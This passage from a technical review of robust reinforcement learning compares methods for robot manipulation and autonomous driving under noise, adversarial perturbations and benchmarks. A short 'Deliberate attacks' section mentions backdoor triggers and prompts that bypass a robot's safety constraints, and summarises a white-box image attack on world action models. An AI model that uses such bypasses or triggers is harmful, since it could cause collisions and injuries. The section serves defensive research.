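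The second penalty, with $\beta = 0.0005$, keeps the mean command $\mu_\theta$ close to that of the previous version of the model, $\theta^-$. Zhang and colleagues say it protects against altered commands, based on a bound on the gap to an expert policy. But the bound has separate terms for the size of the updates and the size of the command noise, so smaller updates do not reduce the noise term. The bound is also loose because it contains a factor $L_f^H$, where $L_f$ limits how much the dynamics magnify a deviation in one step and $H$ is the number of steps. With $L_f = 1.05$ and 200 steps, that factor is about 17,000. The proof assumes that the reward varies smoothly, but the main reward here jumps from 0 to 1 on success.

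A variant called RobustVLA-C adds a curriculum, which raises the noise in training when the success rate exceeds 80% and lowers it when the rate falls below 60%. The tests used five changes to the images from both cameras:

- a shift of up to 30% of the image size
- a rotation of up to 30 degrees
- changes in colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness
- one to three blocks that hide part of the image
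- patches of random noise

Three further tests added Gaussian noise to the motor commands, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A joint test combined image rotation with command noise of 0.1. The table shows average success rates in percent over the four LIBERO suites.

| Model | Five image changes | Command noise 0.1 | Command noise 0.2 | Command noise 0.3 | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
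| π0 | 66.5 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 18.4 | 45.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6 | 87.4 | 52.3 | 20.7 | 69.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 80.8 | 84.7 | 48.1 | 18.8 | 78.2 |
| RobustVLA | 82.5 | 88.5 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 78.7 |
| RobustVLA-C | 82.2 | 88.9 | 53.3 | 21.8 | 82.1 |

Ordinary post-training made the model slightly worse under command noise, and adding the two penalties more than reversed the loss. But RobustVLA's success rate is only about 2 points higher than that of OpenVLA-OFT before any post-training on the image changes, and about 1 point higher under command noise, averaged over the three noise levels. Three of the five image changes hardly hurt OpenVLA-OFT, which still succeeded in over 95% of episodes. Most of the gain on image changes comes from rotated images, where success rose from 75.1% to 82.6%. RobustVLA succeeded in only 42.1% of episodes with shifted images. The tables don't show how much results vary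 across training runs, so differences of a point or two may not recur.

The joint test shows a larger gain, but its scores are hard to reconcile with the others. On the suite of long tasks, the three post-trained models succeeded in 51% to 56% of episodes with rotation alone and in 72% to 78% with rotation plus command noise, even though extra noise should not help. This may be because these models were trained under the joint perturbation, which would make it unfair to compare them with models that were not.

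### Worst-case noise without reinforcement learning

The October paper is by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*. Their method uses a fixed set of demonstrations, with no rewards and no practice. It builds on flow matching, the procedure by which π0 learns to generate actions. Training blends a demonstrated action chunk $A$ with random noise to give $A^\tau$, where $\tau$ is the share of the demonstration in the blend. The network $v_\theta$ learns the velocity $u$ that carries the noise in a straight line to the demonstrated chunk. Guo and colleagues add a second loss for the most damaging small change $\delta$ to the chunk:

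$$\min_\theta\; \|v_\theta(A^\tau,o)-u\|^2 + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le 0.03} \|v_\theta(\hat A^\tau,o)-\hat u\|^2 ,$$

where $o$ is the observation, and $\hat A^\tau$ and $\hat u$ are the blend and velocity for the altered chunk $A+\delta$. A similar term covers altered images and instructions, for which the network must still produce the original actions. At each training step, a selection rule balances the kinds of input perturbation that have raised the loss most against those that it has seldom tried.

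The change $\delta$ maximizes the imitation loss but may not do the most harm to the task. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the loss and the success rate, which supports using the loss as a stand-in for task performance. But the demonstrations don't show what happens after a mistake, so this training can make commands steadier without teaching the arm to recover.

On LIBERO with 17 perturbations, the method raised π0's average success rate from 62.6% to 76.6%, while success without perturbations barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.5%. Training with random input perturbations, a form of domain randomization, gave an average of only 61.8% under the same 17 perturbations. The method raised success by an average of 27 points under the six observation perturbations, 9 under the five command perturbations, and 8 under the three kinds of altered instruction.

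Guo and colleagues also report that π0 fails completely when the noise in its commands reaches 0.1, whereas in the November paper it still succeeds in 77.5% of episodes at 0.1. The two papers probably define or scale the noise differently, so their results may not be directly comparable.

They also tested their method on a real Fairino FR5 arm, with 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks and ten trials per task for each of four kinds of noise. The physical disturbances included altered motor calibration, a neon light and imperfect speech recognition. The image noise was the same as in simulation. On the first task, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of trials and their method in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, the figures were 65% and 95%. Each figure comes from 40 trials, so a 30-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

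### Perturbations that were absent from training

RIPT-VLA did not train on the altered conditions in LIBERO-Plus, so its results there directly test whether ordinary post-training carries over. It scores 68.4% on the full benchmark, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, and outperforms OpenVLA-OFT on only one of the seven factors, lighting, by 2 points. Learning from success and failure on the nominal tasks evidently did not make the model more robust.

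*Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports a similar test of a newer model. The model received reinforcement learning only in SimplerEnv, a manipulation simulator, and was also evaluated on DOMINO, a benchmark with moving objects, which that training did not include. Success on DOMINO rose from 25.7% to 26.6%. This 0.9-point improvement is weak evidence that the gains extend beyond the training environment, though the paper presents it as a sign that they do.

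Robustness training may do better, but there is little evidence. In the October RobustVLA tests, an external force pushed the simulated robot, which had not happened in training. The method raised success from 37.1% to 40.8%, a much smaller gain than on the image perturbations. The researchers did not repeat this test on the real arm because it could have damaged the robot. The November paper leaves changed dynamics and external disturbances to future work, and its curriculum uses the same two broad kinds of noise as its tests. The strongest command noise in those tests may still have been new to the model, because the published settings let the curriculum raise the noise to at most 0.22 by the last training round, while the test level was 0.3. At that level, RobustVLA-C succeeded in 21.8% of episodes, about 1 percentage point more than OpenVLA-OFT.

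### Image noise on a real arm

Lin and colleagues tried a different remedy, meant to reduce the excessive influence of images. They cut existing demonstrations into about 33,000 short movements, described each in words, and pretrained a model to produce the movement from the description and the arm's joint readings, without images. They then fine-tuned it with images on 300 demonstrations for a real xArm6 arm. Both stages use imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but their test is one of the few that compare the same real-robot policies with and without image noise.

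The arm had to press one of several buttons or place a drink in one of nine grid cells, as instructed. Each policy made 20 attempts per task. Each table entry gives the success rate in percent without noise, then with Gaussian noise added to the images.

| Pretraining | Press button | Place drink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 40 | 40 / 15 |
| With images | 50 / 20 | 55 / 65 |
| Without images | 85 / 55 | 95 / 80 |
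| Both kinds mixed | 75 / 65 | 90 / 75 |

One policy placed the drink 13 times with noise and 11 times without. That difference is well within chance, since 13 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 43% to 82%. Pooling the two tasks gives firmer results. Under noise, the policy pretrained without images succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts and the one with no pretraining in 11, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The policy with mixed pretraining succeeded in 28, too close to 27 to show a difference between the two kinds of pretraining.

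It is less clear whether this is robustness. Averaged over the two tasks, noise lowered success by 22.5 points both without pretraining and with image-free pretraining, but by only 10 points after pretraining with images. Image-free pretraining mainly produced a more capable policy, which still succeeded more often after the same drop. Lin and colleagues also set the noise separately for each task, making it three times as strong for the drink task as for the button task. They fine-tuned only one policy per method, so the test doesn't measure how much another training run would change the results.

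### Deliberate attacks

An attacker may also choose the disturbance. Besides false images, Li and colleagues list hidden triggers planted during training and prompts that bypass a robot's safety constraints. The possible consequences include collisions and injuries.

In *PASA-KV*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked world action models, which are closely related to VLAs but link action generation to an internal model of how the scene will develop. The attacker had full access to the model, knew the tasks and altered a small part of the camera image. In simulation, the attack lowered the success rate of one model, FastWAM, from 92.4% to zero. Two models with different architectures, LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy, still succeeded in 87.2% and 89.2% of episodes under the same type of attack. On a physical robot, a separately trained FastWAM policy could complete three tasks at least some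 of the time without the attack, but failed all ten attempts at each task under it. A high success rate without an attack therefore doesn't show that a model is robust, and the two resistant models may have other weaknesses that this type of attack doesn't exploit.

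## Driving policies under attacked sensors and adversarial traffic

Driving researchers use two kinds of adversary, one that falsifies what the car's policy observes and one that controls the surrounding vehicles. In most of this work, the policy drives in a simulator and reads a list of vehicle positions and speeds instead of a camera image.

### Why the attacker aims for a collision

Three recent papers by overlapping teams use the same simulator, SUMO, and give the car the same reward at each step:

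$$r_t = \frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} - c_t .$$

Here $v_t$ is the car's speed, $v_{\max}$ is 15 metres per second, and $c_t$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. A car that drives at 13 metres per second for all 30 steps of an episode earns 26 points. The same car earns 12 if an attacker makes it crash at step 15, which ends the episode, and 0 if the attacker keeps it stopped from the start. An adversary that minimizes the return, as in RARL or ATLA, would therefore stop the car rather than crash it, and the policy would get little practice at avoiding crashes.

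All three papers reward the attacker only for collisions, which makes the game general-sum instead of zero-sum.

The harm an attack does also depends on its timing. A car that misjudges an oncoming vehicle well before a junction can correct the mistake a second later, but one wrong acceleration during the crossing may cause a crash. Two of the papers therefore limit the number of steps at which the attacker may interfere. Another reason for the limit is that training under constant attack can make a policy needlessly cautious everywhere.

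The policy controls only the car's acceleration. The attacks are white-box and work much like PA-AD. A trained network picks a target acceleration for the car, and a gradient search finds false readings to produce it. The attacker can alter every number the policy receives but can't move any vehicle. The numbers describe the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, direction and motion of the nearest vehicle in each of six directions. If distances are scaled to the 200-metre sensing range, a budget of 0.05 allows an error of 10 metres.

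### About three false readings per episode

A limit on the number of attacks makes the attacker hard to train, because most early attempts use up the budget without causing a crash. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, give it an expert to imitate. They collected 250,000 decisions from attackers that an earlier method had trained, kept only those from successful attacks, and trained an ensemble of networks to reproduce them. The new attacker learns with PPO and pays a penalty for departing from this expert. The weight of the penalty is

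$$\beta = \eta\,\big(R^* - \bar R\big)^k ,$$

where $\bar R$ is the attacker's recent average return, $R^*$ is the best possible return, and $\eta$ and $k$ are constants. The penalty fades as the attacker improves, so a mediocre expert doesn't hold it back for long.

The tests cover a left turn across oncoming traffic at a junction without traffic lights, and a merge from an on-ramp. The attacker could falsify at most four steps per episode, with a budget of 0.05. Without an attack, the policies crashed in at most 2% of episodes. The table gives collision rates under attack, in percent, averaged over five trained attackers.

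| Driving policy | Left turn, no expert | Left turn, expert | Merge, no expert | Merge, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.7 | 63.7 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| SAC | 72.3 | 81.2 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| TD3 | 39.2 | 80.5 | 65.5 | 56.0 |

On average, the guided attackers used about three of their four attacks. Expert guidance raised the mean collision rate from 64% to 72%, but more than four fifths of this gain came from the left turn with TD3. The unguided attackers' results varied widely there (standard deviation of 23 percentage points), while the guided attackers all did about equally well. Two simpler ways of using the same expert also reached collision rates of 78% and 80% there. The main benefit therefore seems to be fewer failed training runs, and the fading penalty adds little.

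The driving policies may have been easy to attack because Fan and colleagues trained each for only 14,000 time steps, compared with the million that Schulman and colleagues used for simulated robots. Even so, a policy that almost never crashes in ordinary tests can crash in most episodes after a few well-timed errors.

### Training against such an attacker

IGCARL, from Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, trains the driving policy against an attacker that may interfere at every step. The policy maximizes its driving reward under two constraints:

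$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i Q_i^{\text{adv}}(o,a)\big] \le 0.01, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\|\pi(o)-\pi(o')\|^2\big] \le 0.01 .$$

The attacker's critics, $Q_1^{\text{adv}}$ and $Q_2^{\text{adv}}$, estimate how likely an action is to lead to a collision. The first constraint requires this estimate to be low for the policy's action $a$ under the true observation $o$, so that training under attack doesn't worsen ordinary driving. The second keeps the action under the false observation $o'$ close to $a$, much like the SA-PPO penalty. Each constraint has a weight that rises while the policy violates it and falls otherwise, so nobody has to set the penalties by hand.

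One weakness of the first constraint is that the critics learn to rate the actions the attacker requests, which the policy may not execute when the budget is small. If requests for hard acceleration seldom succeed, the critics may rate hard acceleration as safer than it is.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan et al., 2026) presents CARRL, which limits the attacker to five steps in an episode of up to 30. One part of the attacker's network decides when to attack, and another decides which acceleration to aim for. The second part learns only from attacked steps, since its output has no effect at the others. Because attacked steps are scarce in the driving policy's experience, CARRL stores them separately and draws half of every training batch from them. It applies a consistency constraint like IGCARL's, but only to the attacked steps.

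Both papers test the left turn and retrain the same six other methods. SAC_Lag and FNI add safety constraints or a learned estimate of danger but do not train against attacks. DARRL is an earlier method that trains against attacks. Each cell gives two success rates in percent, first from the IGCARL tests, which allow attacks at every step, and then from the CARRL tests, which allow at most five attacks.

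| Driving policy | No attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 / 100 | 3.5 / 17.8 | 1.0 / 12.7 |
| SAC | 100 / 89.2 | 35.4 / 43.0 | 6.5 / 12.8 |
| TD3 | 74.4 / 87.3 | 3.4 / 42.3 | 5.3 / 17.5 |
| SAC_Lag | 100 / 96.3 | 16.8 / 68.0 | 4.8 / 48.2 |
| FNI | 100 / 100 | 50.3 / 43.7 | 7.0 / 23.3 |
| DARRL | 98.5 / 81.7 | 57.3 / 48.2 | 68.2 / 42.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 / – | 74.5 / – | 87.2 / – |
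| CARRL | – / 100 | – / 96.3 | – / 95.6 |

IGCARL's collision rates at the two budgets are 25.5% and 12.8%, compared with 42.8% and 31.8% for DARRL. CARRL's are 3.7% and 4.4%, while the best competing method, SAC_Lag, crashes in 31.8% and 50.5% of episodes. CARRL's collision rate rises to 38.7% at a budget of 0.07, so its protection falls off sharply somewhere above 0.05.

The attacks were probably not the strongest possible. A budget of 0.05 permits every error that a budget of 0.03 does, yet IGCARL and DARRL succeed more often at 0.05. Unless each budget had its own trained policy, the attacker at 0.05 missed errors that the attacker at 0.03 had found. DARRL also does better against unlimited attacks than against five attacks. Different training runs may explain this, since DARRL's scores also differ by 17 points without any attack. The two halves of the table therefore don't show whether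 IGCARL or CARRL is better, and the CARRL paper does not include IGCARL in its comparison.

IGCARL's stated improvement of at least 27.9% is relative (19 percentage points in absolute terms) and holds only at the two larger budgets. At the budget of 0.01, IGCARL succeeds in 96.0% of episodes, slightly fewer than DARRL, SAC_Lag or plain SAC.

CARRL may lead simply because its car drives more slowly. Without an attack, it averages 10.98 metres per second, compared with 12.97 for PPO. At the maximum braking of 7.6 metres per second squared, it can stop in 7.9 metres instead of 11.1. Wei and colleagues consider the lower speed a reasonable trade-off for safety, and it may be, but no other method in the comparison drove as slowly. Testing a PPO policy with a speed limit of 11 metres per second would show how much of CARRL's gain comes from training against the attacker. IGCARL gives up much less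 speed, averaging 12.57 metres per second against 13.05 for PPO.

CARRL also had fewer collisions under unlimited attacks than a version trained against those attacks. Its success rate was slightly lower, so more of its episodes must have ended without the car either crashing or getting through the junction.

The IGCARL paper also reports a result relevant to defences that smooth a policy's response to errors. Under small gradient-based changes to the observation, TD3 changed its action less than any other method except IGCARL. But against the trained attacker, TD3 succeeded in about 5% of episodes or fewer at the two larger budgets.

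### Searching for dangerous traffic

Other road users can endanger a car whose sensors work perfectly. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary control the car ahead. Their method, FRARL, replaces RARL's trained adversary with falsification, a search for conditions under which a system breaks a stated rule. The rule is a formula in temporal logic, which can express requirements over time:

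$$\square\,(\neg\,\text{collision} \wedge \neg\,\text{reverse}),$$

or "at every moment, no collision and no driving backwards". A program can score how close an episode came to breaking such a rule. For the collision part, this score is essentially the smallest gap between the cars during the episode, so a near miss at 2 metres counts as worse than one at 20. The search uses the score as follows:

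1. It draws many starting positions, speeds and acceleration patterns for the car ahead.
2. It simulates each one with the current driving policy.
3. It keeps those with the lowest scores and shifts its sampling distribution towards them.
4. It repeats this until the distribution settles, and the policy then trains on the scenarios found.

The lead car always starts at least a safe distance ahead. With a maximum deceleration of 10 metres per second squared and a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, this distance is

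$$\frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2 \times 10} + 0.3\,v_f ,$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following car and the lead car. At 30 and 20 metres per second it comes to 34 metres. Like FARR's penalty, this restriction keeps the adversary from choosing crashes that no policy could avoid.

Wang and colleagues trained ten policies per method and tested them on 28,037 scenarios built from recordings of German motorway traffic. A braking assistant received a penalty only for collisions and reversing. An adaptive cruise control system also received penalties for following too closely or too slowly. The table gives collision rates in percent.

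| Training method | Braking assistant | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.59 | 0.24 |
| RARL | 2.70 | 0.17 |
| FRARL | 0.015 | 0 |

FRARL's braking assistant crashes in about four of the 28,037 scenarios, and PPO's in nearly 1,300. The results are similar when the lead car accelerates randomly. Wang and colleagues attribute RARL's weaker result to its adversary, which aims for low reward and not necessarily danger. This can't explain the braking assistant's result, because there the adversary gains only when the car crashes or reverses. It seems more likely to matter that the falsification search gets useful feedback from near misses and chooses the starting distance, which is random in the RARL tests.

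A more informative reward lowered plain PPO's collision rate from 4.59% to 0.24%, a larger improvement than RARL's adversary produced. The task is also very simple, with two cars on one straight lane, and the search becomes harder with each additional vehicle it controls.

### Traffic made of copies of the policy

In self-play, one policy drives every vehicle, so there is no need to design an adversary, and the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an Apple simulator that uses this method. One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

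Randomization keeps the copies from behaving identically. Each vehicle gets its own type and dynamics, from bicycle to heavy truck, and its own reward weights. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives these settings for its own vehicle but not for the others, so it has to handle neighbours with unknown intentions. The simulator also adds noise to the vehicle's state and motion, and stretches and mirrors its eight maps. This is average-case training over a varied population, with no adversary searching for the worst traffic.

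Gigaflow's policy averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and up to one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. These figures don't show that the policy drives more safely than people do, because the same policy also drove the surrounding traffic in Gigaflow's test, so every vehicle shared the same learned behaviour.

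The policy collided much more often when tested among other kinds of drivers. In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded Waymo traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so this is at least one collision every 24 kilometres. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a simulated driver swerved into the car or because the scenario began with a collision. Those five alone amount to at least one per 880 kilometres. These short scenarios contain many merges and difficult turns, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving, but it shows how strongly the figure of 3 million kilometres depends on the surrounding traffic.

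The Gigaflow policy beat the best specialized methods on the Waymax, nuPlan and CARLA benchmarks, even though it did not train on recorded human driving. The Waymax and nuPlan results are better evidence of generalization than the CARLA results, because Gigaflow's training maps are variants of CARLA's.

*TerraZero* (2026), which describes self-play in procedurally generated simulation without human demonstrations, credits Gigaflow with policies that are robust to changed conditions but criticizes it for using only synthetic maps and giving all vehicles the same dynamics. The criticism of the maps is sound, but the one about dynamics seems to conflict with Gigaflow's own description, in which vehicles differ in type and turning radius.

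### What broke in the Tartu study

In August 2026, a team at the University of Tartu published *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), an attempt to build a similar system for Tartu. They trained a Transformer and a simpler network with memory, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, in the open-source simulator PufferDrive on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Training took eight to ten days on one graphics processor, which gave the Transformer 57 years of driving experience and the simpler network 630.

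The table shows results on three sets of CARLA routes. Each cell gives the driving score, which combines route completion with infraction penalties, followed by the percentage of the route completed.

| Routes | Gigaflow | Transformer | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 93 / 97 | 29 / 84 | 30 / 56 |
| LAV | 99 / 99 | 17 / 80 | 27 / 52 |
| Longest6 | 92 / 99 | 23 / 67 | 18 / 36 |

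Most of this gap came from problems with traffic rules and navigation rather than crashes with other road users. Across all three sets, the Transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, which Sisask and colleagues consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

Of 110 red-light violations inspected, about 84% occurred because the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line, which CARLA counts as a violation and the training simulator did not. In the other 16%, the policy had learned to avoid the simulated stop line, which covered only the car's own lane, by swerving into the oncoming lane. Stop-sign violations occurred because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs and training did not penalize failing to stop. Of 117 such violations, 62% occurred when the car had no need to yield, 24% occurred when it yielded at the wrong place,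 and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

The car also left its route in 45% of scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. It got stuck in 17%, sometimes because it met an oncoming car while trying to overtake, both braked, and neither gave way. *SPACeR* (2025) names differences from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, because such policies may not coordinate safely with people. The standoffs are the same kind of coordination failure, although they involved CARLA's scripted drivers.

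The clearest result for robust training concerns the dynamics. At first the simulated cars took sharp curves at impossible speeds, so the researchers limited tyre friction and drew the coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 for each car. On a curve of 20-metre radius, this limits the speed to between about 12 and 16 metres per second, depending on the coefficient. They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Unlike Gigaflow, they hid these factors from the policy. Policies trained without this randomization made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a second simulator, because they steered too much or too little.

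The Transformer managed this without memory, so correcting its steering ten times a second may be enough for errors of this size.

Sisask and colleagues changed the map, the networks, parts of the reward and the amount of training at once, so their results can't show which change reduced performance the most. By their account, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet its policy hardly ever ran a red light. That policy had about 170 times as much driving experience as their Transformer, which may be part of the reason.

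### How far traffic lists stand in for cameras

Almost none of these experiments tests vision. CARLA can produce realistic camera images, but both Gigaflow and the Tartu policies were given the exact positions of other road users when they ran in it. *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any on-board sensor can supply the information that self-play policies use.

The attack experiments limit the change to each number, which excludes some errors that a perception system can make. Overlooking a motorcycle, for example, removes it from the list, which changes its distance, direction and speed all at once and by far more than the budget of 0.05. The budget also allows combinations that a camera system may never produce, such as a vehicle that appears closer at every step while its reported speed is that of a vehicle moving away. High success rates under IGCARL's or CARRL's attacks are therefore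 weak evidence that a policy can handle fog, glare or a hidden cyclist.

Training with images at Gigaflow's scale takes a lot of computation. Gigapixel, the simulator in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), renders simple camera views for 50,000 vehicle steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, Gigaflow's trillion steps would take about 230 days, or 29 days on eight processors. The larger obstacle is the computation needed to run and update a large vision network at each step, which the paper calls prohibitive for direct reinforcement learning. Instead, the camera policy drives and learns to imitate an expert's actions in the situations it reaches. The paper reports that the learned behaviour carries over to real-world observations after light adaptation of the perception component. Pictura draws the boxes and lanes from the driver's viewpoint and leaves out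 appearance. This view can show one vehicle hiding another, but training on it can't prepare a policy for rain on the lens or a printed patch on a sign.

A traffic list is a more realistic input for cars that have a separate perception system. The Tartu team's vehicle has such a system, and because it doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, the researchers left that distinction out of training too. Such training still lacks realistic errors in the list. The best evidence on how a policy handles them comes from Gigaflow's results on Waymax and nuPlan, whose lists derive from real sensor recordings and contain hidden objects, missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. The policy coped well with these errors although its training included only simple noise. However, these were accidental perception errors, not errors chosen to cause a crash.

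## What the benchmarks measure and what they show

Most published results on robust training come from a method's own designers, who choose the tasks, the perturbations and the competing methods. A benchmark fixes these choices so that many methods can be compared on the same tests. At least seven benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning have appeared since 2020, and they differ widely in which perturbations they include.

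### Seven benchmarks

The Real-World RL suite (2020) covers practical difficulties such as delay. ODRL (2024) tests transfer from one set of dynamics to another. RRLS (2024) focuses on uncertain dynamics for MuJoCo robots. According to Schott and colleagues, it includes ready-made components for domain randomization, replaced actions and adversarial dynamics. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) offers more than sixty tasks, twelve of them for the robot arms of the Robosuite simulator. In one of these, a second arm gets in the way of the arm doing the task.

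Two benchmarks from June 2026 attack policies that have already been trained. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) alters a policy's observations and tests filters meant to remove the changes. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attacks the camera images of agents that use a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop. RobustRLlib, the October 2026 library by Chen and colleagues, is the only one of the seven that runs a large collection of robust training methods.

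The table follows Chen and colleagues' comparison, with a row added for ARB4WM. The second column shows how many of four things a benchmark changes: observations, commands, dynamics, and rewards or costs.

| Benchmark | Changes, out of four | Delay | Appearance or goal | Combined changes | Robust training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite | 3 | yes | no | yes | 0 |
| RRLS | 2 | no | no | partly | 4 |
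| ODRL | 1 | no | no | no | 0 |
| Robust-Gymnasium | 4 | no | yes | yes | 4 |
| RoAd-RL | 1 | no | no | no | 0 |
| ARB4WM | 1 | no | no | no | 0 |
| RobustRLlib | 4 | yes | yes | yes | 17 |

The count of 17 includes three versions of ATLA, which trains a policy against a learned adversary that falsifies the policy's readings, and two versions each of RARL and domain randomization. The library omits M2TD3, EPOpt and RAPO, so it provides little evidence about methods that optimize for the worst dynamics in a set while learning by interaction.

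### How RobustRLlib scores a policy

RobustRLlib contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones. Some learn online, by interacting with a simulator, and others learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience. Chen and colleagues test them under 273 perturbation configurations, each a fully specified change such as 20% more gravity for Hopper. The main comparison uses 220 of them and runs 20 of the 23 algorithms. Another 44 test one kind of change at a time, and the remaining 9 test combined changes. No algorithm runs under all 273, because the online and offline methods have separate tests. In the standard tests, Chen and colleagues train each algorithm five times and run each resulting policy for 20 episodes per configuration.

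Returns on different robots are not comparable, so Chen and colleagues convert the average return $\bar R$ into a normalized score:

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}} .$$

For Hopper, $R_{\min} = -20.27$ is the return of a random policy and $R_{\max} = 3234.3$ that of an expert policy. A return of 2,000 therefore scores

$$100 \times \frac{2000 + 20.27}{3234.3 + 20.27} = 62.1 .$$

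On HalfCheetah, where the expert's return is 12,135, the same 2,000 scores only 18.4. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100.

A score of 100 also means different things in different tasks. In Hopper it is expert performance, and in LunarLander it is the return of one of the standard algorithms without perturbations. For an arm that has to move its gripper to a point, it would require zero distance to the target at every step, which is impossible unless the gripper starts there. The practical meaning of a 10-point difference therefore depends on the task.

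### What the shrinking lead consists of

Chen and colleagues sort the 220 configurations into four levels of severity. On the three walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. At the mildest level, the robust methods lead the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points, which on Hopper corresponds to a return of about 335. At the most severe level, both groups score lower and the lead shrinks to 5.1 points.

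This comparison mixes the effect of robust training with that of the algorithm underneath. Chen and colleagues separate the two by also comparing methods with their own base algorithm, where the library includes it:

| Type of method | Lead over all standard algorithms | Lead over own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning rule or experience | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, altered simulator | 9.6 | 6.6 |
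| Offline, altered learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generated future states | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The three methods that generate future states have the largest lead in the first column, but most of that lead comes from IQL, the strong standard algorithm they are built on. For the last two rows, the 95% confidence interval of the lead over the base algorithm includes zero. The online gains are more convincing, though part of the 5.5-point gain may come from ATLA's longer training, which Chen and colleagues kept from its original release.

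The mix of methods in each group could also affect the main comparison. Six of the 14 robust methods learn online, but only two of the six standard ones do. If online methods scored 20 points higher for reasons unrelated to robustness, and every method counted equally, this imbalance alone would put the robust group 1.9 points ahead.

The main comparison is also narrow. Of its 220 configurations, 212 change the dynamics and eight alter the robot's commands. None falsifies an observation, delays a signal or changes an image. The fall from 10.3 to 5.1 points is therefore almost entirely a result about model mismatch. Domain randomization has an advantage in these tests because its training on the walking robots varied the same three properties that the tests change, by up to 10%.

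### Manipulation and vehicle control

Walking robots account for 144 of the 220 configurations, manipulation for 16 and vehicle control for 36. Chen and colleagues average the results within each task, then weight all tasks equally, so walking makes up half of the overall score, and manipulation and vehicle control a sixth each.

In the online manipulation task, an arm only has to move its gripper to a target point, without grasping or pushing anything, while its body shape changes by up to 60% or its motor strength falls to as little as a tenth of normal. In the offline task, a simulated hand with 28 motor commands has to open a door whose latch has two to five times its usual friction. This is closer to real manipulation, but the methods learn from recordings of an expert, which contain few of the situations that follow a mistake. Neither task tests whether a policy can handle a slippery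 object or a misplaced part.

In CarRacing, the online vehicle task, a policy drives a car around a track using images of 96 by 96 pixels. The tests vary the car's shape and motor strength and set the road's friction between 0.6 and 1.2 times its usual value, but they don't alter the images. The offline vehicle task uses a lunar lander instead of a car and varies gravity, engine power and wind. Neither task includes other traffic, so the scores don't measure how well a policy handles the collisions and standoffs that the Tartu driving policies had trouble with.

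The ranking of algorithms depends on the task. On the walking robots, algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC and its robust variants, generally score higher. In CarRacing, algorithms that learn only from recent experience, such as PPO and ATLA, do better. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent experience may be more useful when a policy has to learn vision and control together. A team that chose its base algorithm from the walking results could therefore choose a weaker one for driving.

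### One kind of change at a time

Chen and colleagues run a separate set of tests on Hopper to find out what each method protects against. Among the online methods, SAC with domain randomization does best under changed dynamics and delayed commands, while ATLA with memory and the SA penalty does best under false observations and altered commands. The best offline method depends on the kind of change.

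Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target does not reliably predict where it is strongest. The online results support a milder conclusion, because randomization leads under changed dynamics and ATLA leads under false observations, which are the categories they target. Each also leads in a second category it was not designed for. This is useful in practice, but the evidence comes from one simulated one-legged robot, and Chen and colleagues note that the ranking depends on the task and the exact perturbation.

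The latency tests use short delays. A Hopper policy acts every 8 milliseconds, and the tests delay its readings by up to 16 milliseconds or its commands by one step. The program interpolates between stored readings to avoid rounding a delay to whole steps. A third test, on an arm, varies how long the robot holds each command. Real delays can be much longer. On the physical two-armed robot that Chen and colleagues used to calibrate another experiment, commands took effect after 83 milliseconds.

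Delay also reveals differences between policies that otherwise look equally good. In one test, commands to a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest returns under other changes kept the robot upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

### Several changes together

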